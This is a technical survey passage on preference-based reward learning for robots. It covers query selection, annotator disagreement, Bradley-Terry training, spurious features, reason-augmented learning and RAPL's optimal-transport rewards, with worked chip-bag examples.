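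A pair of videos chosen for its information gain can still be a poor question to ask a user. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) give an example from a simulated car in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. In one video the car crashes repeatedly into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and drives backwards. They switched to showing driving that would be optimal under different plausible reward weights. Choosing from recorded rollouts avoids impossible behaviour, but it limits the questions to what the robot has already done. The usual formula for information gain also doesn't account for where the user's attention goes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this by modelling the user's answer with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature in each question.

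Choosing which videos to compare is harder when the reward model takes images as input. A reward function with four hand-coded features has only four weights, while a network that scores images has far more. Calculating information gain requires a varied sample of networks that all fit the user's answers so far. Researchers often train about five networks separately to get this sample, which is slow and yields few candidates. The encoder also has to learn which parts of the image matter before its uncertainty is much use for choosing comparisons.

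Zhou and Biyik (*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, 2026) tested a less computationally demanding approach on images from three simulated tasks. They first trained a whole network, including its image encoder, on 150 comparisons. They then froze the encoder and averaged its embeddings over each ten-frame segment, which reduced 211,680 pixel values to 512 numbers. The method then updates only the last layers, and only along 500 directions in the space of their weights. After each answer, it revises a probability distribution over those directions, from which it can draw as many candidate networks as needed.

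Active selection looked better than random selection overall, but the result varied between the three tasks. In the main experiments, which used exact simulator states instead of images, the advantage wasn't statistically significant for this method, though it was clear for the five-network approach. The 150 starting comparisons are also a problem when only a few can be collected. Tian and colleagues, for example, trained each of their hardware rewards on 20 rankings. Someone with 20 questions to ask could reasonably choose them by hand, using a table like the one for the chip bag.

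Other methods use simpler selection rules. *SENIOR* (2025) picks segments with clearly different motion, and *SPEAR* (2026) favours pairs that are both informative and likely to get an answer from the VLM it queries.

### Cost and noise

Tian and colleagues used 20 rankings per task. At their pace of 200 rankings per eight-hour day, this would take about 48 minutes, which is plausible to ask of a user.

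People also disagree about robot videos. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge 200 pairs in each of two settings, balanced among pairs with two successes, two failures, and one of each. All three agreed on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other, compared with 25% if they had answered at random. Because there were only two possible answers, this means two annotators agreed about 86% of the time on average. In *PROVE* (2026), two annotators agreed on 95.4% of 1,000 rollouts when they judged only whether the robot had completed the task, though the studies used different videos. Agreement on pairs of successes, which matter most for preferences, may be below 86%, since a success is usually easy to tell from a failure.

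These figures mix mistakes with real differences in taste. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about robot behaviour, separates them by asking the same person the same question twice. An engineer can repeat a few pairs in the same way, preferably swapping the left and right videos. If a user reverses 20% of the repeated answers, and the mistakes are independent, each answer has about an 11% chance of being wrong, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 89% of that user's answers. *RobotArena ∞* found that annotators were more accurate when they had to write down their reasons.

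Many experiments avoid these costs with simulated annotators, which answer using the true reward. Zhou and Biyik's simulated annotator makes mistakes on 5% to 15% of pairs, mostly when the returns are close, but real people also make mistakes on easy pairs. A simulated annotator works from exact positions, so it never misses a collision that the camera barely shows, and its preferences don't shift as it sees more videos. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels from real people instead, none of the five methods they tested predicted the answers well, and none did better with actively selected pairs than with random ones.

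### One user or many

Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's labels were hard to learn because they combined different preferences. Their method is designed for a single annotator.

Pooling users' answers can make firm but opposing preferences look like one mild preference. Suppose seven of ten users always choose the edge grip and three always choose the squeeze, perhaps because it is less likely to drop the bag. The Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled answers with a difference in return of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. It would learn the same difference from one user who mildly prefers the edge grip and picks it 70% of the time. A robot trained on this model may therefore use the edge grip for everyone. If the users split evenly, the model learns no difference in return between the grips, even though every user has a firm preference.

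Annotators are likely to differ in what they prefer. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study of can-moving videos prioritised either safety or efficiency, and a reward pooled across them would fall somewhere between the two. Adding annotators helps when they share a preference and disagree only through carelessness, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

The alternative is a reward model for each user. Katz and colleagues trained one for each of 15 drivers, using the driver's answers to 100 actively chosen questions about a simulated car. Adding a learned feature to four hand-coded ones improved predictions of 14 drivers' answers to new questions by 2% to 21%. But the study didn't compare the personal models with a pooled one, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from personal taste.

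A hundred questions per person is a lot to ask. Comparisons pooled across users could teach the model what nearly everyone wants, such as not dropping things, and a few more from each person could teach it that person's other preferences. How the robot grips something like the chip bag should depend on the user's own answers.

### Answers in words

A user who picks one video over another doesn't tell the robot which difference mattered. One remedy is to have users compare videos on named criteria. In Yang and colleagues' work on comparative language, the user watches a single rollout and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

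To interpret such remarks, the researchers first train two encoders, one for rollouts and one for sentences. Each training example has two rollouts and a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. Training aligns the sentence's embedding with the difference between the rollouts' embeddings. If a rollout has embedding φ and the remark has embedding ψ, then φ + ψ represents an imagined rollout that is farther from the stove.

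Each remark yields several comparisons, which train the reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula. The imagined rollout should score higher than the one the user saw. It should also score higher than the imagined results of other remarks, such as "move faster", because the user could have asked for those and didn't.

Ten people tried this on a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and, separately, 20 ordinary comparisons. A remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even with typing, because users had only one video to watch. Users' ratings of the resulting behaviour also improved faster overall with remarks, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks. Nine people found remarks time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found remarks convenient.

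The remarks work only when they describe differences that the encoders have learned. For the spoon task, Yang and colleagues trained the encoders on 192 rollouts that varied in speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. The encoders received readings from the arm as well as images. A remark such as "Hold it by the edge" would be of little use until someone had recorded rollouts with different grips and described how they differ.

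## Training a network to predict reward directly from comparisons

Direct reward prediction uses comparisons to train a single network that maps images straight to a reward. Christiano and colleagues established this approach in 2017, and *SPEAR* still trains its reward model for robot manipulation this way. Tian and colleagues call it "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and use it as a baseline for RAPL.

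### The standard recipe

For Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues' network takes four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which give it some information about motion. Four convolutional layers, which scan the images for local patterns, feed a layer of 64 units, which feeds a single output, the reward for that moment. The early layers act as an image encoder but have no separate training, so the network has to learn both which visual features to detect and how much reward to assign them from the comparisons.

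For each comparison, the training program runs the network on every frame of both clips, adds up each clip's rewards and puts the two returns into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is

loss = −log P(preferred clip wins) = log[1 + exp(−(R(preferred) − R(other)))]

If the person can't compare the clips, Christiano and colleagues discard the pair.

A training step is easy to follow by hand if we replace the network with a weighted sum of two features. Suppose the features are whether the gripper holds the chip bag by its edge and whether a mug is on the table behind the bag. The user prefers clip A, where the gripper holds the edge, to clip B, where it squeezes the bag. Somebody happened to clear the mug away between the two recordings.

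| | Frames with edge grip | Frames with mug | Return before the step | Return after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Clip B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both weights start at 0, so the predicted probability of the user's answer is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each weight then changes by

learning rate × (1 − P) × (frames with the feature in A − frames with it in B)

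With a learning rate of 0.2, the grip's weight becomes 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 and the mug's becomes 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3. Clip A now has a return of 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3, the probability rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. The model now predicts this answer much better, but it gives the mug a larger weight than the grip because the mug is visible in more frames. In a full network, the same calculation also adjusts the layers that detect grips and mugs.

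Christiano and colleagues needed about 700 human comparisons per task to nearly match training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks, where the reward network received the simulator's measurements. For the Atari games, where it received images, they used 5,500 comparisons per game and the results were more mixed.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, which reduces the number of human judgments required. It starts from a ranked set of recordings and needs no further human judgments during training. Twelve ranked recordings of a game give 66 pairs, from which T-REX cuts about 6,000 pairs of short clips, labeling each pair according to the ranking of the full recordings. Policies trained on the resulting rewards beat the best recording in seven of eight games. However, the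 6,000 labels contain no more information about human preferences than the original 66, and some are wrong because a good recording can contain a bad moment.

T-REX also never starts the clip from the better recording earlier than the other clip. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random cutting, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as the game advances. This is risky for learning a user preference because, if the preferred clip is often from a later stage of the task and never from an earlier one, the network can predict many labels from progress alone. To teach a network about grips, it would be safer to cut both clips from the same stage.

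### What comparisons leave open

The predicted choice between two clips depends only on the difference between their returns, so adding a constant to every frame's reward doesn't change the prediction if the clips are the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the learned rewards to an average of zero before training a policy.

The constant does matter when rollouts differ in length. In the example of the off-limits zone, the detour takes five frames and returns −9, while the straight path takes four and returns −10. Subtracting 2 from every frame changes the returns to −19 for the detour and −18 for the straight path, which reverses the preference. Training only on clips of equal length doesn't determine this constant. If the robot's attempts can end early, its arbitrary value may therefore affect whether the robot ends an attempt quickly or prolongs it.

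Comparisons also don't determine which moment in a rollout made it preferred. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, and that it is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy. One harmless change is to assign each state a value and add to each step's reward the increase in value over that step. Without discounting, these additions sum over a whole rollout to the final state's value minus the first state's. If all rollouts start from the same state and the final value is always zero, the additions affect neither the comparisons nor the best policy. But with only 20 or 200 comparisons, far more rewards fit the data, including some whose best policies differ.

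Some methods rely on assumptions about which moments matter. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train a model to predict how a scene will develop, and assign more of the reward to states that matter more for the prediction. Their policies earned on average 20% more true reward on a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead weights each moment inside the Bradley-Terry sum, with larger weights for moments that resemble expert behaviour. Neither assumption comes from the user. The user minds the moment when the fingers close on the middle of the bag, but that moment may matter little for predicting where the bag goes next.

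People may not choose between clips by adding up the rewards in each. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that regret predicts people's choices between short clips better than summed reward does. Regret measures how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done.

A sum of separate frame scores also can't represent a preference that depends on a combination of moments far apart in the video. For example, a spoon in a salad looks the same whether or not the robot has just stirred raw egg with it. Torne and colleagues therefore base each frame's score on that frame and all the frames before it.

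### Features that accompany the preferred behaviour

The mug in the worked example is a spurious feature: it accompanies the preferred behaviour but isn't a reason for the preference. Repeating the same comparison doesn't help, because every step raises the two weights in the same ratio of 2 to 3. The model would then rank a squeeze with the mug in view (0.9) above an edge grip without it (0.4). If the user compares those two videos and picks the edge grip, one more training step raises the grip's weight to 0.45 and lowers the mug's to −0.07.

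Images contain very many features that, like the mug, could match the user's preferences by chance. Suppose each of the 49,152 numbers in a 128-by-128 colour image were higher in one video or the other purely by chance. The probability that a given number is always higher, or always lower, in the preferred video across ten comparisons is 2/1,024, so about 96 of the numbers would predict all ten answers. Twenty comparisons would probably rule out all of these, but a network can combine pixels in so many ways that some combinations would still fit. Katz and colleagues could learn a useful extra feature from 70 comparisons per driver partly because their network's input was only four numbers.

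More comparisons gradually remove coincidences of this kind, but not systematic links between a feature and the preferred behaviour. If an engineer recorded all the edge grips in the afternoon, the light will predict the user's answers however many the user gives. The arm's pose is even harder to separate from the preferred behaviour, because reaching for the edge of a bag requires a different pose from reaching for the middle.

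Engineers can hide known shortcuts from the network. Christiano and colleagues black out the score display in Atari games because a network could otherwise read the reward off the screen, and Brown and colleagues hide both the score and the number of lives left. But it is hard to list everything in a kitchen that might vary with the grip.

In *CUPID* (2025), background colour misled a real robot, although the learned model was a policy rather than a reward model. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion mostly appeared with one background colour. The policy tended to fail against the colour associated with horizontal pulling. After the researchers filtered out misleading demonstrations, it succeeded 84% of the time against that colour.

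### High accuracy and a useless reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether plentiful, error-free comparisons prevent the problem. They used three simulated tasks with known rewards: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 rollouts of an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They paired every rollout with every other, giving 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label which rollout in each pair was better. The reward network received positions, angles and forces, including everything needed to compute the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

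| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one. The poor behavior therefore came from errors in the reward, not from a failure to optimize it.

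In the reaching rollouts, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward. The learned reward therefore gave speed a small positive weight, and the policy got a large reward by folding the arm and spinning it far faster than in any recorded rollout. In the feeding rollouts, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so its reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

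Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching but not feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had learned the wrong rule for it. Feeding success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140, while scratching success stayed near zero at every dataset size. Mistakes in the comparison answers made the policies worse, often with no drop in test accuracy.

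Tien and colleagues also hid the information about the food from the feeding reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99.0% without that information, so only the reward model needed it. Video may cause the same problem with chips if it doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezes.

These experiments didn't use images, which would probably make the failure worse because they contain many more irrelevant inputs. The results don't measure by how much. The failure isn't inevitable. In a simulated running task, the reward models trained on the two larger datasets no longer favoured the worse policy. But the true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, and a preference about grip is unlikely to be so simple.

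### Adding the user's reason

If the user says why one video is better, the training program can use the reason to narrow down the features. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, do this with a method called ReCouPLe. A language model turns the task description and the reason into lists of numbers, θ and ψ, and stays fixed during training. A trainable encoder turns the video into a list φ of the same length, and the reward is φ·θ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The method then splits the video's embedding into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

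φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The reward splits in the same way, into φ_reason·θ and φ_rest·θ. The loss has three parts:

- The usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed only from the reason's part of the reward, so that this part has to explain the user's choice.
- A penalty equal to the squared difference between the two videos' remaining rewards, so that nothing else explains it. A looser version only requires the reason's part to differ by more than the remainder does.
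- A penalty if the reason's part makes up too large a share of the total reward.

For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the encoder gives clip A the embedding (2, 3) and clip B (0, 0). The clips differ by 1.6 in the reason's part of the reward and by 1.8 in the rest. Ordinary training uses the total difference of 3.4, which already predicts the user's answer with probability 0.97, so the loss is only 0.03 and training changes the encoder little. When training uses the reason, the first loss depends only on the 1.6 and equals 0.18, while the second is 1.8², or 3.24. The large second loss strongly pushes the encoder to shrink the 1.8 difference, so that the clips' rewards differ only because of the stated reason.

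These formulas don't guarantee that the direction for "it holds the edge" represents the grip. If the mug appeared with the edge grip in every recording, the encoder could represent the mug along that direction and still satisfy all three parts. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by training on several tasks that share a reason but have opposite spurious features.

In their main test, a simulated arm handles one of two cubes, and the preferred video always shows it handling the larger one. In training, the larger cube is red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing. The reason is always that the cube is larger. After training on 500 comparisons per task, the researchers swapped the colours and measured how often the model still ranked the videos correctly. With images as input, the results for the stricter version were:

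| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

The model trained only on pulling had learned almost nothing but colour. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, because colour no longer predicted the answer across tasks. Adding reasons closed most of the remaining gap. With only two tasks, adding reasons raised accuracy on picking from 16.7% to 70.7%.

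Another test linked the preferred videos to the colour of the floor. After the colours were swapped, ordinary training on both tasks ranked 36.7% of pairs correctly in one task and 22.7% in the other. The looser version of ReCouPLe, which suits comparisons made for many different reasons, as these were, ranked 79.3% and 90.0% correctly.

Users may not need to explain every choice. In a version of the picking task that used simulator measurements instead of images, accuracy after the colour swap was 82.0% with a reason for every comparison and 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of them. Adding comparisons helped less without reasons. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy from 57.3% to 69.3% with ordinary training, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with the strict version that used reasons. Reasons didn't help in every case. For pulling, with measurements as input and four tasks,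 ordinary training did slightly better than training with reasons (90.7% against 86.0%).

These experiments all ran in simulation, where a program supplied both the answers and the reasons. Real people may give vague or incomplete reasons, or reasons they thought of only after choosing. For a single task like the chip bag, it would be wise to vary the background as well as ask for reasons, since the cube experiments relied on other tasks to break the link with colour.

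Users can show with less effort that something doesn't matter by declaring a tie. If the user sees the same grip with and without the mug and declares a tie, training reduces the mug's effect on the predicted reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which is about language models, cites evidence that training on ties reduces reliance on spurious features overall, and proposes a way to choose the most useful ties. An engineer could probably produce tied pairs without the user by editing the background of existing videos.

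### Signs of trouble

High accuracy on the training comparisons but poor accuracy on held-out ones suggests that the network has memorised its examples. The held-out pairs should come from separate videos, as in Tien and colleagues' tests, because a network may recognise a video from a training pair. Christiano and colleagues hold out about 37% of their comparisons and adjust the training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. With only 20 comparisons, testing on held-out pairs is a weak check, because if five are held out, a model that guesses at random gets at least four right about 19% of the time.

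A model can score well on held-out videos by relying on a spurious feature that those videos share with the training videos. The one-task pulling model scored 100% on new pairs with the original colours. A harder test set would include videos from another day or another table, and pairs in which the suspected feature accompanies the behaviour the user dislikes.

Attention maps can show which parts of an image affect the reward. To make one, Brown and colleagues cover one 3-by-3-pixel patch at a time and record how much the predicted reward changes. If covering the mug changes the reward more than covering the gripper does, the network is relying on the wrong object. But a network can attend to the right objects and still learn the wrong reward. In the game Pong, T-REX's network attended mainly to the ball and the paddles, yet its reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. A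 map for the feeding robot could likewise highlight the spoon without revealing that the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head.

The most direct way to check whether the network relies on a background feature is to change only the background. An engineer can edit the mug out of a video, or record the same motion twice under different lighting, and compare the scores. The size of the change matters relative to the score difference produced by the behavior the user cares about. In the worked example, after the first training step, removing the mug lowers the score by 0.9 while losing the edge grip lowers it by 0.4, so the mug could reverse the ranking. If removing the mug lowered the score by only 0.02, the engineer could ignore it. Testing for reliance on the arm's pose requires new recordings in which the arm reaches the same grip in different ways.

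## Aligning the image encoder first, then rewarding similarity to a preferred video

In direct reward prediction, the network must learn from the same few comparisons both which visual features matter and how much reward to assign to each. RAPL uses the comparisons only to train the image encoder. It then computes the reward with a fixed formula that measures how closely a rollout's embeddings match those of a video the user likes. The formula has no weights to learn, so it needs no further labels.

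Tian and colleagues base this formula on an idea from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. The idea is that the right reward makes the robot's behaviour indistinguishable from what the person would ideally do. But whether two behaviours count as the same depends on which features one compares. For a user who wants intact chips, two edge grips filmed against different backgrounds are the same behaviour. A generic encoder may embed them very differently because of the background, so rewarding similarity would be misleading until someone corrects the encoder.

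### What it means to align an encoder

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* uses the term "representation misalignment" for an encoder that doesn't capture what people care about. It argues that researchers should work on this directly, as well as on teaching the robot the task. To do that, they need a way to say how far an encoder and a person agree. Tian and colleagues define agreement using triplets of videos. For an encoder φ and a distance d between embedded videos, they collect every triplet in which video i is closer to j than to k:

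S(φ) = {(i, j, k) : d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))}

The method assumes that the person, like the encoder, has an internal representation with its own set of triplets. The encoder is aligned to the extent that the two sets agree.

Nobody can observe the user's representation, and even 100 videos give 485,100 possible questions about which of two videos is more like a third. RAPL therefore samples a few triplets and infers similarity from how the user ranks the videos in each by preference. If the user ranks A above B above C, RAPL takes A as the anchor and infers that B should lie closer to A than C does.

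Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, do ask about similarity. The user sees three simulated robot motions and picks the two most alike, whichever of them is better. If P and Q are the chosen pair and N is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

so training continues until N is farther from both by at least the margin α. The researchers then freeze nothing about the user's taste into the encoder: a separate reward model learns each person's preferences from ordinary comparisons. One encoder can therefore serve a user who wants a mug carried low over the table and another who wants it high.

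RAPL skips the second round of questions, but this ties the encoder to one user's ranking. SIRL's separation of similarity judgements from preferences is also less clean in practice than in theory. In Bobu and colleagues' user study, some participants struggled to weigh one feature against another when judging similarity, which suggests that their preferences influenced their answers. SIRL's benefit in the study was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation, partly because people found the robot's motions hard to analyse on screen.

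### Training on a ranked triplet

RAPL uses the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of returns:

P(B is closer to A than C is) = exp(−d(A, B)) / [exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))]

Suppose A and B both show an edge grip and C shows a squeeze, but A and C have the same mug in the background. A generic encoder might give d(A, B) = 0.5 and d(A, C) = 0.3, so the probability is 0.45. Training raises this probability by changing the encoder so that the grip influences the embedding more and the mug influences it less.

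Tian and colleagues maximize the sum of these probabilities over all triplets. They call this maximum likelihood, which normally sums the logarithms of the probabilities. The two objectives differ most on triplets that the encoder gets badly wrong. At a probability of 0.2, a small increase in the gap between the distances raises the logarithm five times as much as it raises the probability. Training with the plain sum therefore corrects the encoder less strongly on such triplets, which also makes it less sensitive to a user's occasional mistakes.

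In the simulated experiments, the encoder was ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained to classify photographs. Tian and colleagues replaced its classification layer with one that turns the 512 numbers it receives into 32, and trained only that layer. Training on the comparisons therefore adjusts about 16,000 weights instead of the network's roughly 11 million. But the new layer can only recombine those 512 numbers, so if they don't encode where the fingers hold the bag, training on more comparisons can't add that information.

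The encoder learns from the probability formula which differences matter, but not that A is good. The preferred video used later determines which direction is better. For example, suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. B is closer to A than C is, as the ranking requires. A user with the opposite taste would make C the anchor, and the same embeddings would fit that ranking too, because B is closer to C than A is.

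### Matching the frames of two videos

The distance d has to compare whole videos. Comparing frames at the same position, such as frame 10 with frame 10, would go wrong if one robot started a second late. RAPL instead uses optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible.

The first ingredient is a cost for matching two frames with embeddings x and y. Tian and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions:

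c(x, y) = 1 − x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Each frame of a video with T frames then gets a weight of 1/T. A transport plan μ is a table that says how much of frame t's weight goes to each frame s of the other video. Every row and every column must add up to 1/T, so the plan has to use all of both videos. (RAPL's formulas assume videos of equal length, though optimal transport also works with unequal ones.) The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

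d(A, B) = min over μ of Σₜ Σₛ c(aₜ, bₛ) μₜ,ₛ

Tian and colleagues write a minus sign in front of this sum. With that sign, the Bradley-Terry formula would favour the more distant video, so d has to be the positive cost.

In this example with invented costs, each video has three frames, in which the robot reaches for the bag, grips it and lifts it. Preferred video B matches A exactly, frame by frame, while the cost between any frame of disliked video C and any frame of A is 0.6.

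| Frame | Cost with A's reach | Cost with A's grip | Cost with A's lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, reach | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, grip | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B, lift | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, reach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C, grip | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C, lift | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For B, the optimal plan puts each frame's weight of 1/3 on the diagonal, where the cost is 0, so d(A, B) = 0. For C, every plan has the same cost, and d(A, C) = 0.6. The probability that B is closer to A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.65.

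The probability is only 0.65 for such a clear case, but the formula caps it at 0.88 because distances based on cosine costs can't exceed 2. Training therefore keeps pushing the videos further apart.

Real videos also differ from each other less uniformly than C differs from A. The robot may reach for the bag in the same way whether or not it is about to squeeze it. If C's first frame matched A's exactly, d(A, C) would fall to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60.

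### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Finding the cheapest plan exactly is a linear program, which is slow for long videos. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed adding a term that rewards spreading the weight out:

minimise Σₜ Σₛ c(aₜ, bₛ) μₜ,ₛ − εH(μ)

H is the entropy of the plan, which is largest when the weight is spread evenly, and ε sets how much entropy counts. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version several orders of magnitude faster than standard solvers solve the original. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes the algorithm as rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn. Each cell starts at exp(−c/ε), so matches with small c get large entries.

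Suppose two videos of two frames each give a starting table with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Every row and column should add up to 0.5.

| Step | First row | Second row | Column totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the rows | 0.417, 0.083 | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.667, 0.333 |
| Rescale the columns | 0.313, 0.125 | 0.188, 0.375 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Rescale the rows again | 0.357, 0.143 | 0.167, 0.333 | 0.524, 0.476 |
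| After many rounds | 0.345, 0.155 | 0.155, 0.345 | 0.500, 0.500 |

Each rescaling of the columns upsets the rows slightly, but the errors shrink quickly.

The faster calculation blurs the matching between frames somewhat. With ε = 0.1, the distance between A and B in the chip example is about 0.0002, close enough to the exact answer of 0. With ε = 0.5, a quarter of each frame's weight goes to the wrong frames, and the distance rises to 0.22 even though the videos match perfectly. The distance from A to C stays at 0.6, so the probability that B is closer to A than C is falls from 0.65 to 0.59. Setting ε too high can therefore hide part of what the encoder has learned.

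### From the match to a reward

After training, Tian and colleagues freeze the encoder. To score a new rollout, they match it to a preferred video, D, and charge each frame for its share of the cost:

r(t) = −Σₛ c(φ(rollout frame t), φ(D frame s)) μ*ₜ,ₛ

where μ* is the plan that the Sinkhorn algorithm found. If D is video A, every frame of B earns 0. Every frame of C has a weight of 1/3 and a cost of 0.6, so it earns −0.2. The return is 0 for B and −0.6 for C, which is the negative of the distance in each case. A policy that maximises this return is therefore trying to reproduce the preferred video, as far as the encoder can tell.

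The weights always add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average over the rollout's frames. A longer route isn't penalised merely for having more frames, whereas a plain distance reward penalises the detour around the off-limits zone for its extra frames.

Users may like several ways of doing a task, such as holding the bag by its left or its right edge. RAPL therefore keeps a set of preferred videos, ten in the simulated experiments, and matches each rollout to the closest one:

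D* = the video D in the set with the smallest d(rollout, D)

This way a robot that uses the left edge isn't penalised for failing to use the right one.

The reward for a frame also depends on what happens later in the rollout. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that two rollouts can begin with identical frames and actions and still get different rewards for them. In the chip example, a robot that reaches, grips and lifts earns 0 for its grip. If it reaches, grips and then stalls, the two identical grip frames share the demonstration's grip and lift frames, and each earns −0.15, even though the robot gripped equally well both times. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the same action in the same situation earns the same reward, so this dependence can make training less stable. It also means the final rewards aren't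 available until the attempt is over.

### The preferred videos

Since the encoder doesn't represent which direction is better, RAPL depends on its preferred videos. In the appendix to their first paper, Tian and colleagues take these from the videos the user has already ranked, which avoids asking for more. But the best of three videos isn't always good. If only 20% of the ranked videos showed a good grasp, as with the initial policy's cup grasps, 51% of random triplets would contain no good grasp, and the top-ranked video would only be the least bad of the three. Someone therefore has to check that each preferred video shows the behaviour the user wants.

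One mistake in this set can do a lot of damage because RAPL scores each rollout against the closest preferred video. If one of ten preferred videos contains a squeeze by mistake, every rollout with a similar squeeze will match that video closely and earn nearly the maximum reward, even if the other nine contain no squeeze.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, use a summary of the whole preferred set instead of a single video. Their method, SARA, puts everything the user preferred in one set and everything else in another, ignoring which items the user compared with each other. It repeatedly splits each set in half at random and trains an encoder to give halves of the same set similar embeddings and halves of different sets different ones. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the rollout so far and that of the full preferred set. A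 few wrong labels have little effect on such a summary. In simulated control tasks, SARA's policies performed about equally well with 0% and 20% of labels wrong, while some competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. SARA used simulator states and actions, so these results don't show how well it would work on video. A single summary may also work less well than RAPL's closest match when a user accepts several very different behaviours.

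### What the rankings have to contain

A preference ranking is suitable for training RAPL only if it also reflects how similar the videos are. This works when the videos differ along one scale, such as distance from an off-limits zone. It is less convincing when the robot can fail in different ways. Suppose the best of three videos shows the robot dropping the bag from a low height, the next shows it squeezing the bag, and the worst shows it dropping the bag from high up. RAPL then trains the encoder to treat the low drop as more similar to the squeeze than to the high drop. This is a strange notion of similarity, though it may do little harm as long as the encoder keeps all three far from the preferred videos.

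Even if the user cares only about whether the grip is good or bad, the encoder learns little from many triplets. RAPL learns by comparing B and C with the anchor, so how much it learns depends on the mix of good and bad grips in the triplet. The percentages below assume random triplets and use the approval rates from the hardware tests, 40% for the chip bag and 20% for the cup.

| Grips in the triplet | What the encoder learns | Share of chip-bag triplets | Share of cup triplets |
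|---|---|---|---|
| Three good | Nothing about good against bad | 6% | 1% |
| Two good, one bad | Good grips belong together, apart from the bad one | 29% | 10% |
| One good, two bad | One bad grip is more like the good one than the other is | 43% | 38% |
| Three bad | Nothing about good against bad | 22% | 51% |

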